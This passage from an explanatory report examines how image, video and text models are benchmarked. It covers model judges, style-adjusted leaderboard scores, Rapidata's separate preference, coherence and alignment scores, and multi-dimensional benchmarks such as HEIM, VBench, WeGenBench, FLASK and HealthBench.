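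The researchers made simpler tests from single images to find out which attributes the judges could recognize at all. For anatomy, they rendered human figures from a 3D model and gave half of them joint positions outside the normal range. For composition, they placed two household objects side by side or one above the other, and asked whether a prompt correctly described the objects' relative positions. For style, they asked whether a picture matched a named style such as anime or realism. Guessing would give about 50% on each test.

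| Test | Human | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model trained for these tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 78% | 52% | 52% | 58% |
| Composition | 99% | 75% | 71% | 91% |
| Style | 79% | 62% | 60% | 82% |

The judges were close to guessing on anatomy, and they often called a running or kicking figure impossible. A fourth test, of aesthetics, used another model's ratings as the correct answers, so it measures agreement with that model more than taste. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the results show that a model judge can agree fairly well with people overall and still miss a fault that people see easily.

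### Writing without errors

Errors can explain only part of a preference, since people still prefer one poem to another when neither contains a mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test of such preferences with 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, covering eight kinds of writing. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual problems or ignoring the prompt.

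Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different. The length matching was fairly loose. Among the English texts, the preferred ones varied in length about three times as much as the others.

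Ying and colleagues then tested how often AI systems chose the text that the annotators preferred. Some were reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings so that developers can use the predictions to train other models. Four reward models that output a score directly chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 model judges did so 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, an older test in which the worse answer often has a clear fault.

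Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, averaging about 65% accuracy across both languages. The abstract gives their accuracy as 81.8%, but that is one model's score on the English pairs. Writing out reasoning didn't help the general-purpose judges in the same way. OpenAI's o3, for example, was right on 48% of the English pairs.

The researchers also report that scores vary widely between genres, with one reward model scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry. This is weaker evidence, because the percentages for that genre suggest it had only 11 pairs, so 18.2% would be two out of 11. Two reward models also have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error.

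The human labels here come from trained annotators with a rubric for creativity, so they don't show what a crowd would choose. In these studies, model judges gave errors more weight than people did, and they were poor at predicting people's taste once the errors were gone. Replacing human voters with model judges would therefore change how much errors and taste count toward the score.

### Adjusting the score for style

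Leaderboard operators know that voters reward length and formatting. Their main response is to keep a single score and subtract the estimated effect of style. Chatbot Arena introduced an adjustment of this kind in August 2024, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar one for Scale's own leaderboard, where people compare two answers in the middle of an ordinary chat. The method adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

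$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma(\beta_i-\beta_j+\gamma_1 d_1+\gamma_2 d_2+\gamma_3 d_3).$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the logarithm of model $i$'s strength. In Scale's version, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the differences between the two answers in length, number of formatting elements, and loading time. The fit estimates the strengths together with the $\gamma$ weights, which are the same for all models. The leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$ alone, which amounts to predicting the votes as if both answers had the same length, formatting and loading time.

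The fit can separate the effect of length from model strength because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. Suppose model A beats model B 70% of the time when its answer is 500 tokens (word fragments) longer, and 50% of the time when it is 500 tokens shorter. In log-odds, these results are 0.85 and 0. The midpoint, 0.42, is the difference in strength, and the other 0.42 is the effect of 500 tokens. If A writes the longer answer in 90% of contests, it wins 68% of all votes, a lead of 131 Elo points. Adjusting for length reduces this lead to 74 points.

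On Scale's leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the opposing answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The table shows how the adjustments changed some of the ranks among 13 models in September 2025. Each figure is a model's best possible rank, so ties are common.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 4 |
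| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Applying all three adjustments changed the leader, but no model moved more than three places. The Gemini models lost the most because they wrote the longest answers. The formatting adjustment alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth because its answers were often plain text.

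In *Polyrating*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) apply the same idea to a wider range of influences. In public votes from Chatbot Arena, they found that the typical difference in length between two answers gave the longer one about 41 points, when only 50 points separated the first model from the tenth. A model gains the full 41 points overall only if its answers are nearly always the longer ones. Formal language lowered an answer's rating by about 15 points, while being easy to read raised it by 11 and a positive tone by 8. An answer's position on the screen made a difference of only 3 points with human voters, but 38 with a model judge.

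### What adjustment leaves out

An adjustment can only remove influences that someone has measured. Scale's formula has no term for a confident tone or for agreeing with the user, so both can still raise a model's score. Scale acknowledges that unmeasured factors may explain some of the effects it attributes to style.

The adjustment can also remove too much. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and the fit doesn't separate these from padded ones. The problem is clearer with loading time. Voters on Scale's leaderboard preferred slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but some models do spend that time reasoning. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and the adjustment would attribute any improvement from the extra reasoning to the delay.

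Even a perfect adjustment would leave one number per model. In the previous section, two models tied because one was better at alignment and the other at coherence. If their outputs are equally long and equally well formatted, the extra terms are zero and the models still tie. Polyrating goes further and can give each model separate ratings for tasks such as coding, mathematics and questions in Chinese. These ratings show which kinds of prompts a model does well on, but not whether it wins through accuracy, clarity or charm.

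Adjusting for style also doesn't make voters check facts. If they overlook a false claim, their votes for that answer still count in the model's favor, however carefully the operator corrects for length. The operator could add a term for factual errors, but someone would first have to find the errors in each answer, which means scoring factual accuracy as a separate dimension.

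## How does a benchmark with separate scores work?

A split-dimension benchmark asks people several questions about the same pair of images to find out why they prefer one to the other, then gives each model a separate score for each question. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) describes a simple benchmark of this kind, which compared Flux.1, DALL-E 3, Midjourney 5.2 and Stable Diffusion 3. These models are now out of date, but the method is still in use.

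Both researchers wrote for Rapidata, a Zurich company that sells human judgements to AI developers and announced $8.5 million of new funding in February 2026 (Rapidata, 2026). The study also demonstrates the company's product, so Rapidata has a reason to present quick answers from a large crowd as reliable. It has less reason to favour one image model over another, although it advertises that a researcher at an unnamed image laboratory orders more than 100 million annotations a month.

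### The three questions

Raters saw two images that different models had made from the same prompt, and answered one question about them:

- **Preference:** "Which image do you prefer?"
- **Coherence:** which of the two "is more plausible to exist and has fewer odd or impossible-looking things?"
- **Alignment:** "Which image better reflects the caption above them?"

Rapidata took these criteria from earlier work, including OpenAI's 2023 evaluation of DALL-E 3. In that evaluation, reported in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues asked raters about prompt following, style and coherence. Their question on prompt following was close to Rapidata's alignment question. For style, they told raters to imagine using a tool that makes images from text and to choose the image they would prefer to see.

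Their instructions on coherence defined a coherent object as one that could plausibly exist, told raters to look carefully at bodies, faces, text and the placement of objects, and suggested counting the faults in each image. Rapidata reduced this to one sentence, which suits people who spend a few seconds on each pair but leaves them to decide what counts as odd.

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen call the same criterion both "style" and "preference", but the question they asked about it doesn't mention style. The preference score can therefore include some of what the coherence question measures.

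### Hiding the prompt

Rapidata's raters see the prompt only when they judge alignment. Betker and colleagues had done the same so that raters would focus on style or coherence rather than on how well the image followed the caption. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen say the prompt isn't relevant to the other two questions. Rapidata's *Model Ranking Insights*, the documentation for its current software, also says that showing the prompt adds complexity and cost, and recommends showing it only where raters need it to follow the instruction.

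In the bicycle example, a rater who hasn't seen the prompt compares a lovely evening scene with a picture of a two-tailed cat. The evening scene should win on preference and coherence, because the rater doesn't know that it is missing a cat or that its door should be blue. It should lose on alignment, where the rater can see the prompt.

Voters on Arena know the prompt because they wrote it, so leaving out a cat they asked for can affect which image they prefer. Preference scores from Arena and Rapidata therefore measure different things, even though both come from people choosing the image they like better. Rapidata's score is closer to a measure of visual appeal.

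Hiding the prompt keeps alignment out of the raters' judgement of coherence, but a model can still score higher by drawing something easier than the prompt asked for. Rapidata's *Finding the subjective truth*, a blog post about the study, gives the example of a prompt for a sign that says "Diffusion", for which Stable Diffusion returned a very realistic image that completely disregarded the prompt. Ignoring the prompt didn't lower its coherence score, and a model that leaves out the lettering has less to get wrong. The post suggests that images like this might explain why Stable Diffusion scored surprisingly well on coherence.

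### From 282 prompts to two million votes

The prompts came mainly from DrawBench, a collection that tests image models on colours, counting, misspellings, rare words and conflicting scenes. The researchers added prompts from other collections to cover more ordinary descriptions, emotions and spatial relationships. One added prompt described a fluffy pillow on top of a hard chair.

Each model made four images for each of the 282 prompts, so there were 16 images per prompt and 4,512 in total. Every image met the 12 images that the other three models had made from the same prompt. Counting each pair once gives 16 × 12 / 2 = 96 pairs per prompt. The rest is multiplication:

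$$282\times 96=27{,}072\ \text{pairs},$$

$$27{,}072\times 26=703{,}872\ \text{votes per question},$$

$$703{,}872\times 3=2{,}111{,}616\ \text{votes}.$$

These votes came from 144,292 people in 145 countries, who cast about 15 each. Rapidata's *Benchmark models with Model Rank Insights* lists a starting price of $4 per 1,000 responses. At that price, the whole set would cost about $8,400.

Rapidata finds its raters through mobile apps. VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* explains that users of apps such as Candy Crush or Duolingo can choose between watching an advert and answering a few questions. Rapidata's chief executive, Jason Corkill, says that 50% to 60% choose the questions. The company reaches many people this way, but some of them probably want to get back to the app.

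The benchmark had several safeguards against careless answers. Some tasks had an obvious right answer, and the system penalized raters who got them wrong and could stop them from continuing. Raters who answered faster than a set minimum time had to wait five seconds before going on. In alignment tasks, the prompt appeared one word at a time, and raters had to confirm they had read it before choosing an image.

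A session of up to three preference or coherence tasks still took only 12.5 seconds on average, or about four seconds per pair in a full session. An alignment session took about 15 seconds for two tasks, the first an attention check. Checks with obvious answers should catch people who tap at random, but they are less likely to catch someone who looks at both images and doesn't notice a sixth finger.

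Random votes pull every result towards an even split. If one vote in five were random, a model that attentive raters preferred 60% of the time would win only 58% of the votes. A moderate number of careless raters would therefore shrink the gaps between models without changing their order.

The system also translated each prompt into the language of the rater's device. This let many more people take part, but it is awkward for prompts that test misspellings, such as "Tcennis rpacket". Africa was over-represented among the raters, Asia and North America were under-represented, and younger people took part more than older ones. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen consider the sample a reasonable approximation of the world's population.

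### Twelve scores

The researchers fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to the votes on each question and scaled the four generative models' strengths to add up to 100, so the average score is 25.

| Model | Preference | Coherence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1 | 29.86 | 29.61 | 27.36 |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.17 | 22.92 | 26.76 |
| Midjourney 5.2 | 23.98 | 23.37 | 24.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 21.99 | 24.09 | 21.40 |

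The published formula for updating the strengths has a misprint. Its numerator counts a model's losses instead of its wins. As printed, the formula would pull all four scores towards the same value whatever the votes were. The scores in the table differ, so the researchers presumably used the correct version.

Flux.1 came first on all three questions, so it is the best of the four models under any set of positive weights. But its lead over DALL-E 3 was much smaller on alignment than on preference or coherence. The scores imply that Flux.1 would win 55% of preference votes against DALL-E 3 (29.86 divided by 29.86 + 24.17), 56% of coherence votes and 51% of alignment votes. On the Elo scale, these leads are 37, 45 and 4 points. Someone who cared only about alignment would have had little reason to pay more for Flux.1, but couldn't have learned this from the preference score alone.

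The four models ranked in the same order on preference and alignment, but in a different order on coherence. Stable Diffusion moved from last to second on coherence, and DALL-E 3 moved from second to last. Midjourney was third on all three.

The margins are small, however. The most one-sided result in the table is on preference, where Flux.1 wins an implied 58% of votes against Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion ranks second on coherence because it wins about 51% of votes against both Midjourney and DALL-E 3.

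OpenAI had found a much larger gap on one of the same comparisons. In the evaluation by Betker and colleagues, DALL-E 3 led Midjourney 5.2 by 258 points on prompt following, or about 82% of votes on the usual Elo scale. Rapidata's alignment scores correspond to 52%. The two tests used different raters, and careless votes may have narrowed Rapidata's gap. The prompts also differed, and an alignment score depends on the prompts as much as an overall preference score does. OpenAI tested its own model on long, detailed captions that a language model had expanded, and it had trained DALL-E 3 mostly on detailed captions of this kind.

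### The corrupted images

After finishing the study, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen found that an error had corrupted 19 of Stable Diffusion's prompts and caused bland or senseless images. They estimate that this affected about 1.5% of the comparisons and call the effect on the results negligible.

Their own figures give a higher share. Stable Diffusion's four images for each prompt took part in 4 × 12 = 48 comparisons, so 19 prompts affected 912 of the 27,072 comparisons on each question, or 3.4%. For Stable Diffusion alone, the share was 19 of 282 prompts, or 6.7%.

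This could affect the preference ranking because its gaps are so small. The scores imply that Stable Diffusion won 47.6% of preference votes against DALL-E 3. If the corrupted images won less than about 15% of their votes, Stable Diffusion must have won more than half of the votes on the remaining prompts. Against Midjourney, the threshold is about 18%. No other result in the table is that one-sided, but senseless images might well lose by that much.

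Stable Diffusion's last place on alignment is more reliable. Even if the corrupted images had lost every alignment vote, Stable Diffusion would still have been behind DALL-E 3 on the other prompts and only level with Midjourney. The effect on coherence could be positive or negative, because a senseless image would probably lose a vote on plausibility, while a bland one might win it.

### The pizza that cooks an oven

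One prompt was "A pizza cooking an oven". According to Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, DALL-E 3 was the only model that made the pizza the cook, while the others seem to have treated the prompt as "a pizza cooking in an oven". DALL-E 3 should therefore win the alignment vote.

The coherence question is a problem for such a prompt because raters who can't see the prompt have to decide which image is more plausible to exist. An ordinary pizza in an ordinary oven is clearly more plausible than a pizza doing the cooking, so DALL-E 3 can lose the coherence vote for drawing what the prompt asked for, even if its image has no mistakes. The question could also count against a well-drawn cartoon when the other image looks like a photograph.

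Betker and colleagues had noticed that their raters marked down pictures of imaginary scenes, so for coherence they switched to 250 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, to make sure that every scene could plausibly exist. Rapidata kept the coherence question but used the same 282 prompts, including those describing impossible scenes, for all three questions.

The wording may have contributed to DALL-E 3's last place on coherence. DALL-E 3 won an implied 49.5% of coherence votes against Midjourney, and just seven prompts on which it won 30% of the votes instead of 50% would account for the whole deficit. About 18 such prompts would account for its deficit against Stable Diffusion.

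This is still possible, because Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen didn't score the impossible prompts separately. OpenAI's result fits the explanation. With realistic captions, DALL-E 3 beat Midjourney 5.2 on coherence by 71.0 to 48.9, or about 53% of votes. But OpenAI was testing its own model, with different raters and longer instructions, and neither gap is large. A better test would remove the impossible prompts from Rapidata's data and check whether DALL-E 3 moves up. Rapidata's *Model Ranking Insights Advanced* describes a feature that would now make this easy by letting an operator tag prompts and calculate the standings for any tag.

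### Later versions of the questions

Rapidata later turned the study into a live leaderboard and reworded all three questions. In a 2025 version, Rapidata asked which image "feels less weird or unnatural for its style". This wording lets raters judge a cartoon by the standards of cartoons. It helps less with the pizza, because raters still don't see the prompt and may find a pizza chef strange in any style. The preference question became "Which image looks better overall?", which draws more attention to appearance.

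The company has also tried having people rate single images instead of choosing between two. *Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) describes how raters scored 13,000 images from 1 to 5 for style, coherence and alignment, with at least 20 ratings per image on each criterion. The coherence ratings worked best when raters were asked how many errors the image had. The researchers then reversed the scale so that 5 meant high coherence.

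Raters also marked the words in the prompt that an image got wrong and tapped the places where they saw a problem. These marks are more specific than a low alignment score, but they don't work equally well for every fault. One picture had too few cats and an extra dog. There was no obvious place to tap for a missing cat, and most people tapped one of the dogs.

### One score again

The latest available version of Rapidata's ranking dates from about May 2026. It shows one score for each model:

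| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image 2 | 1223 |
| GPT-Image 1.5 | 1218 |
| Nano-Banana 2 | 1111 |
| Seedream 4 | 1100 |
| FLUX.2 [flex] | 1090 |
| FLUX.2 [pro] | 1077 |

The headline scores appear to be pooled. The 2025 board described its headline ranking as an evaluation "across all criteria", and the current documentation describes a model's Elo score as an aggregate of all the leaderboards in a benchmark. Rapidata's software still keeps a separate leaderboard for each criterion, so a developer can check whether a new version of a model has improved on alignment but got worse on coherence, which the headline ranking alone doesn't show.

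Gaps on a recent leaderboard may also mean something different from gaps in the 2024 table. Rapidata's software now collects several responses for each pair of images and, by default, awards the win to the image most people chose. Suppose each rater has a 55% chance of preferring model A's image to model B's. A leads by 35 Elo points if every vote counts, since it wins 55% of them, but by 142 points if only the majority among 25 raters counts, since it then wins about 69% of the pairs. Real gaps would grow less than this because raters agree more on some pairs than on others, but a larger lead still needn't mean people's preferences are stronger.

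A pooled ranking can hide why one model overtook another. In the 2024 study, Midjourney 5.2 beat Stable Diffusion 3 on preference and alignment and lost narrowly on coherence. In an early version of the live board, Rapidata pooled all the criteria to rank six models, and Stable Diffusion led Midjourney by 938 points to 890. By then Rapidata had reworded the questions and added newer models, and it may have replaced the corrupted images. Separate scores would have shown whether Stable Diffusion had gained on preference, coherence or alignment.

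## Which dimensions do benchmarks separate, and how are they chosen?

Rapidata gives models a separate score for each criterion. Arena asks voters one question and computes a separate ranking from the votes on each category of prompt, so its rankings show how models compare on different kinds of prompts but not on different criteria.

### Sorting the prompts

Arena grouped more than 4 million image prompts by similarity, using a clustering method that doesn't need a preset list of groups. It settled on seven categories: product and commercial design, 3D imaging, cartoon and fantasy, photorealistic imagery, art, portraits, and text rendering (prompts that ask for readable words in the picture). About 43% of prompts fall under photorealistic imagery and about 10% under 3D imaging. A prompt can belong to more than one category, so a vote on an advert with a slogan can count towards both product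 design and text rendering.

Arena also uses an AI model to remove about 15% of prompts, such as requests for a video or a plain-text résumé. After this filtering, strong models' scores rose and weak models' scores fell. Arena says this happened because votes on such prompts blur real differences between models.

Some models' ranks depend heavily on the category. On 28 January 2026, Qwen-image-2512 was 13th overall but sixth for portraits. Flux-2-dev did well in product design, art and text rendering but worse than its peers in portraits. The top places vary less between categories. On 9 April, the same developers held the first four places, in the same order, in Arena's (2026) text-rendering ranking, which used 1,153,893 votes, and its photorealistic ranking, which used 2,086,258. A Microsoft model came fifth on photorealistic prompts and eighth on text rendering. Arena also runs separate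 leaderboards for other tasks, such as editing images, building web pages and searching the web.

A category ranking shows where a model loses but not why. Suppose a prompt asks for a chalkboard outside a bakery that says "Fresh bread at seven". Model P spells every word correctly on a flat grey board. Model Q produces a lovely street at dawn, with a board that says "Fersh braed at seven". If each wins 40% of votes against a model that spells and draws well, both trail it by 70 points in text rendering, even though P's developer needs to improve the pictures and Q's needs to improve the spelling.

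P's scores in other categories are a clue, because P would probably lose votes on portraits too if its pictures were dull. They aren't conclusive, since a model can be good at faces and bad at posters. Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Image-2.6 gained 91 points in text rendering and 79 overall. Better spelling would produce such a gain, but so would better pictures of every kind, and the model improved in every category that Arena measured.

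Splitting scores only by criterion has the opposite weakness. If P gets 90% for alignment over a thousand mixed prompts, its developer can't tell whether the failures involve lettering, counting or the positions of objects. To locate a fault, the developer needs a score for each criterion on each kind of prompt.

### Asking people

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM), by Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), was an early attempt to evaluate image models on a broad set of separate dimensions. It used prompts from 62 sets to compare 26 models on 12 "aspects": alignment, quality, aesthetics, originality, reasoning, knowledge, bias, toxicity, fairness, robustness, use of different languages, and speed. Human raters scored some aspects and software scored others.

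HEIM lists reasoning and knowledge beside criteria such as aesthetics, but they are largely categories of prompts. At least five people scored each human-rated image from 1 to 5 on "How well does the image match the description?" Their answers counted towards reasoning for the prompt "a red box next to a blue box", and towards knowledge for a prompt about the Sydney Opera House. HEIM measures fairness, robustness and language by comparing prompts. Lee and colleagues rewrote captions in another dialect, added typing errors or translated them, and measured how much the scores changed.

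For each aspect, HEIM reports a model's win rate, which is the share of other models it beats. No model was best on every aspect. DALL-E 2 had a win rate of 97% on alignment but 10% on avoiding gender bias, while minDALL-E had 15% and 100%. A version of Stable Diffusion that rewrote prompts to get more attractive pictures had 88% on aesthetics but 4% on quality. These two scores are compatible because the quality question was whether the image looked like a real photograph, and an excellent watercolour should score badly on that.

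A model can also have a high win rate and still score poorly. DALL-E 2 beat every other model on quality, but no model averaged more than 3 out of 5, while real photographs averaged 4.48.

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used fewer criteria and far more images. Its Multi-dimensional Human Preference dataset has 918,315 pairs of images made from 66,389 prompts. Raters judged aesthetics, detail quality, alignment and the overall result. Detail quality covers both distorted hands and objects, which belong to coherence, and the fineness of hair, texture and shadow.

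The criteria can conflict. In one pair, the prompt called for two boats on a river, and the more attractive picture matched it less well. Three people rated every pair, giving each image 1 to 5 on all four scales. For each scale, the researchers turned each rater's two scores into a win (1), a loss (0) or a tie (0.5) for each image, then averaged the three results. If two raters scored the more attractive picture lower for alignment and the third scored both pictures the same, it would get (0 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.17 for alignment, but it could still get 1 for aesthetics. The method ignores the size of the difference, so 5 against 1 counts the same as 4 against 3.

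The dataset was mainly for training a model to predict people's choices on each criterion. Zhang and colleagues report that the model predicted these choices better than earlier scoring models on three datasets. Every rater gave all four scores, so a halo effect is possible. The instructions also told raters to base the overall score partly on the other three.

### Detectors

Human ratings cost money for every new model, so many researchers rate models with software instead. The GenEval benchmark checks whether an image has the right objects, counts, colours and positions (*CodingVBench*, 2026). Other benchmarks break a prompt into questions about the picture.

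*VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), the standard example for video, divides video generation into 16 dimensions. Seven concern how a clip looks, regardless of the prompt: subject consistency, background consistency, flicker, smoothness of motion, amount of motion, beauty, and technical image quality. The other nine concern how well the clip matches the prompt: kinds of object, several objects together, human actions, colour, spatial relationships, scene, visual style, style over time (such as camera movement), and overall consistency with the text.

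Each dimension has its own automatic scoring method and about 100 prompts. For example, the prompt "a red bicycle" tests colour. The video model makes a clip, and a program called GRiT finds objects in the frames and describes them, including their colours. The software then checks whether GRiT described the bicycle as red. This test checks only colour, so a red bicycle whose wheels melt can still pass.

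The test for a steady subject doesn't use the prompt. A neural network converts each frame into a list of numbers, and the software measures how similar the lists are. A clip in which nothing moves gets a nearly perfect score, so Huang and colleagues also included the amount of motion as a dimension. In their results, LaVie scored 97% for a steady background and 50% for motion, while VideoCrafter scored 93% and 90%. Someone who saw only the background scores would choose LaVie even for a video that needs a lot of motion.

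VBench also has 100 prompts in each of eight content categories, such as food, animals and vehicles. The researchers scored models on several dimensions within each category. One model, CogVideo, scored poorly for beauty overall but fairly well on food.

VBench checks its automatic scores against human judgements. Raters judging whether a clip looked like a Van Gogh painting were told to ignore flicker and every other fault. Huang and colleagues found that the automatic scores agreed closely with such judgements on all 16 dimensions, although they compared only four models. Lee and colleagues had found weaker agreement for images, with correlations between human and automatic ratings of 0.42 for alignment and 0.39 for aesthetics. *VGA-Bench* (2026) adds that many video metrics rely on other pretrained models, whose biases can carry over into the scores.

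The VBench leaderboard has grown, and *Position* (2026) used results for 68 models that the VBench team had certified. The leaderboard also reports an overall score, which *Enhancing Autoregressive Video Generation via Representation Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives as $(4Q+S)/5$, where $Q$ combines the seven visual dimensions and $S$ combines the nine that concern the prompt. Following the prompt therefore makes up a fifth of the overall score, although it covers nine of the 16 dimensions.

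Some of the original tests have become too easy. *WorldJen* (2026) found that modern models score between 0.97 and 0.99 on three of the steadiness tests. *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) reports that leading models now differ mainly on harder requests, such as those involving complex spatial relationships.

### Yes/no questions

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VBench-2.0*, responded with 18 harder dimensions in five groups: human figures, creativity, control, physics and common sense. Each dimension has about 70 prompts. Detectors still score some dimensions, but many scores come from a judge model's answers to questions about the clip.

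One prompt describes a river that changes from blue to brown. The judge answers three yes-or-no questions: is the river mostly blue at the start, is it mostly brown at the end, and does its colour change? If the river stays blue, the correct answers are yes, no and no. Depending on the dimension, the clip then scores either one third, if the answers are averaged, or zero, if every answer must be yes. The third question partly repeats the first two, which guards against a single mistake by the judge.

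The four models tested had clearly different strengths. OpenAI's Sora scored 67% for the diversity of its videos, compared with 40% to 53% for the others. But it scored 8% for changes such as the river's, compared with 19% to 24% for the others. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, which the researchers rewrote with an AI tool for the other three models. The rewriting may have made those models' videos more exact and less varied.

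In *WeGenBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) use yes/no questions to evaluate images on a larger scale. They work at Tencent, which makes HunyuanImage, one of the models they tested. WeGenBench scores alignment, aesthetics and text rendering on 4,000 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English. The 2,000 general prompts cover 16 kinds of scene, and the 2,000 text-rendering prompts cover ten. Tags on the prompts mark difficulties such as counting, negation and handwriting.

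The alignment test uses nearly 18,000 questions, with 2 to 20 per prompt. One prompt asks for a white tennis ball hitting a racket, with yellow felt fibres visible, motion lines and a dark court. Suppose six equally weighted questions cover the ball, the racket, the ball's white colour, the fibres, the motion lines and the dark court. GPT-Image-2 drew a yellow-green ball, so it would get 5/6, or 83%, if everything else was right. A picture missing only the ball would get 50%, because questions about a missing object's properties, here its colour and fibres, also count as failed.

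Liang and colleagues present the yellow-green ball as an example of a model's expectations overriding an explicit instruction. But the same prompt also asks for yellow fibres on the white ball. A checklist can't be clearer than the prompt it is based on, and a yellow ball may be a reasonable reading of this confusing one.

A picture can also pass every question and still look wrong as a whole. A second judge, trained on experts' written reviews, therefore gives the entire picture a separate alignment score from 1 to 10.

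For aesthetics, WeGenBench has a model judge compare the picture with reference images that experts have sorted into levels from 0 to 5. The judge starts at level 3 and moves up or down depending on the comparison. If the picture's structure is worse than that of a level-3 reference, the final grade can't exceed 2. A picture of a cat with two tails could lose marks this way. Coherence therefore limits the aesthetics grade in WeGenBench, whereas Rapidata scores it separately.

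To score text rendering, software reads the words in the picture and compares them with the words requested in the prompt. Recall is the share of requested characters that appear in the picture, and precision is the share of the picture's characters that were requested. A poster with the right ten-letter headline and ten letters of invented small print has 100% recall and 50% precision.

| Model | Checklist score | Aesthetics (0–5) | Text segments exactly right | Precision | Recall |
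|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 97% | 2.84 | 57% | 52% | 85% |
| Seedream-4.5 | 96% | 2.81 | 59% | 75% | 91% |
| Nano-banana-2 | 97% | 2.77 | 55% | 43% | 82% |
| GLM-Image | 86% | 2.58 | 56% | 75% | 88% |
| Ernie-Image-Turbo, original prompts | 92% | 2.65 | 56% | 71% | 86% |
| Ernie-Image-Turbo, rewritten prompts | 92% | 2.59 | 56% | 61% | 86% |

GPT-Image-2 had the best aesthetics score and the best score from the second alignment judge, while Seedream-4.5 had the best text rendering score. GLM-Image had the lowest checklist score but nearly matched Seedream-4.5 on text rendering.

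GPT-Image-2 got almost as many segments exactly right as Seedream did, but its pictures contained more text that nobody had requested, so its low precision doesn't necessarily mean that it spells badly. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra words come from automatic prompt rewriting, which some models do before drawing. The two Ernie rows support this, because rewriting lowered precision by ten points and left the other two lettering scores unchanged. The extra words matter to a designer who needs an exact label, but someone who wants a convincing street scene may welcome them.

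WeGenBench measures aesthetics only on the general prompts and lettering only on the text-rendering prompts. It would therefore detect the misspelling on Q's chalkboard, but it would detect the dullness of P's chalkboard picture only if P's general pictures were dull too.

### Skills and rubrics for text

FLASK applied a similar split to chatbots in 2023. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, collected 1,740 instructions from 122 datasets and defined 12 skills:

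- **Logical thinking:** correctness, robustness and efficiency.
- **Background knowledge:** factuality and common sense.
- **Problem handling:** comprehension, insightfulness, completeness and awareness of one's own limits.
- **User alignment:** conciseness, readability and harmlessness.

GPT-4 chose the three most important skills for each instruction, and a person or a model judge scored the answer from 1 to 5 on each. The researchers could also break down the results by ten subject areas and five levels of difficulty. They found that open models trailed commercial ones most clearly in logic and knowledge. GPT-4's scores matched people's slightly better when it judged separate skills (rank correlation 0.68) than when it gave one overall score (0.64).

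Scoring only three skills per instruction takes less work but misses some flaws. If GPT-4 picks correctness, efficiency and completeness for a maths problem, an answer isn't marked down for being impossible to follow. The readability score comes only from instructions where GPT-4 picked readability as especially important.

Newer benchmarks for text often use rubrics, which are lists of specific points that a good answer should cover. OpenAI's *HealthBench*, from 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians in 60 countries. It divides prompts into seven themes, such as emergencies and global health, and also separates five qualities of the answers: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. Inspect Evals has a ready-to-run version that can report both breakdowns.

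A model judge checks each criterion, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric gives 8 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for plain language. An answer that meets only the last two criteria gets 8 out of 16, or 50%, although a doctor might give it zero. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that adding up points this way assumes each criterion contributes independently of the others.

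By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 matched or beat physicians' answers on all five axes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI has since added a harder test, *HealthBench Professional*, with tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Researchers still use the original HealthBench, including for *Rubricon* (2026), which compares automatically written rubrics with expert-written ones.

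| Benchmark | Output | Criteria | Prompt categories | Size | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEIM (2023) | Images | 12 aspects, some of them really prompt categories | 62 prompt sets | 26 models | Raters and software |
| Multi-dimensional Human Preference (2024) | Images | 3, plus overall | 7 | 918,315 pairs | Three raters per pair |
| Arena's image categories (2026) | Images | None | 7 | 88 models in November | Preference votes |
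| WeGenBench (2026) | Images | 3 | 16 general, 10 for text rendering | 4,000 prompts | Model judges and text-reading software |
| VBench (2023) | Video | 16 | 8 | About 100 prompts per dimension | Detectors and other software |
| VBench-2.0 (2025) | Video | 18 | None | About 70 prompts per dimension | Model judges and detectors |
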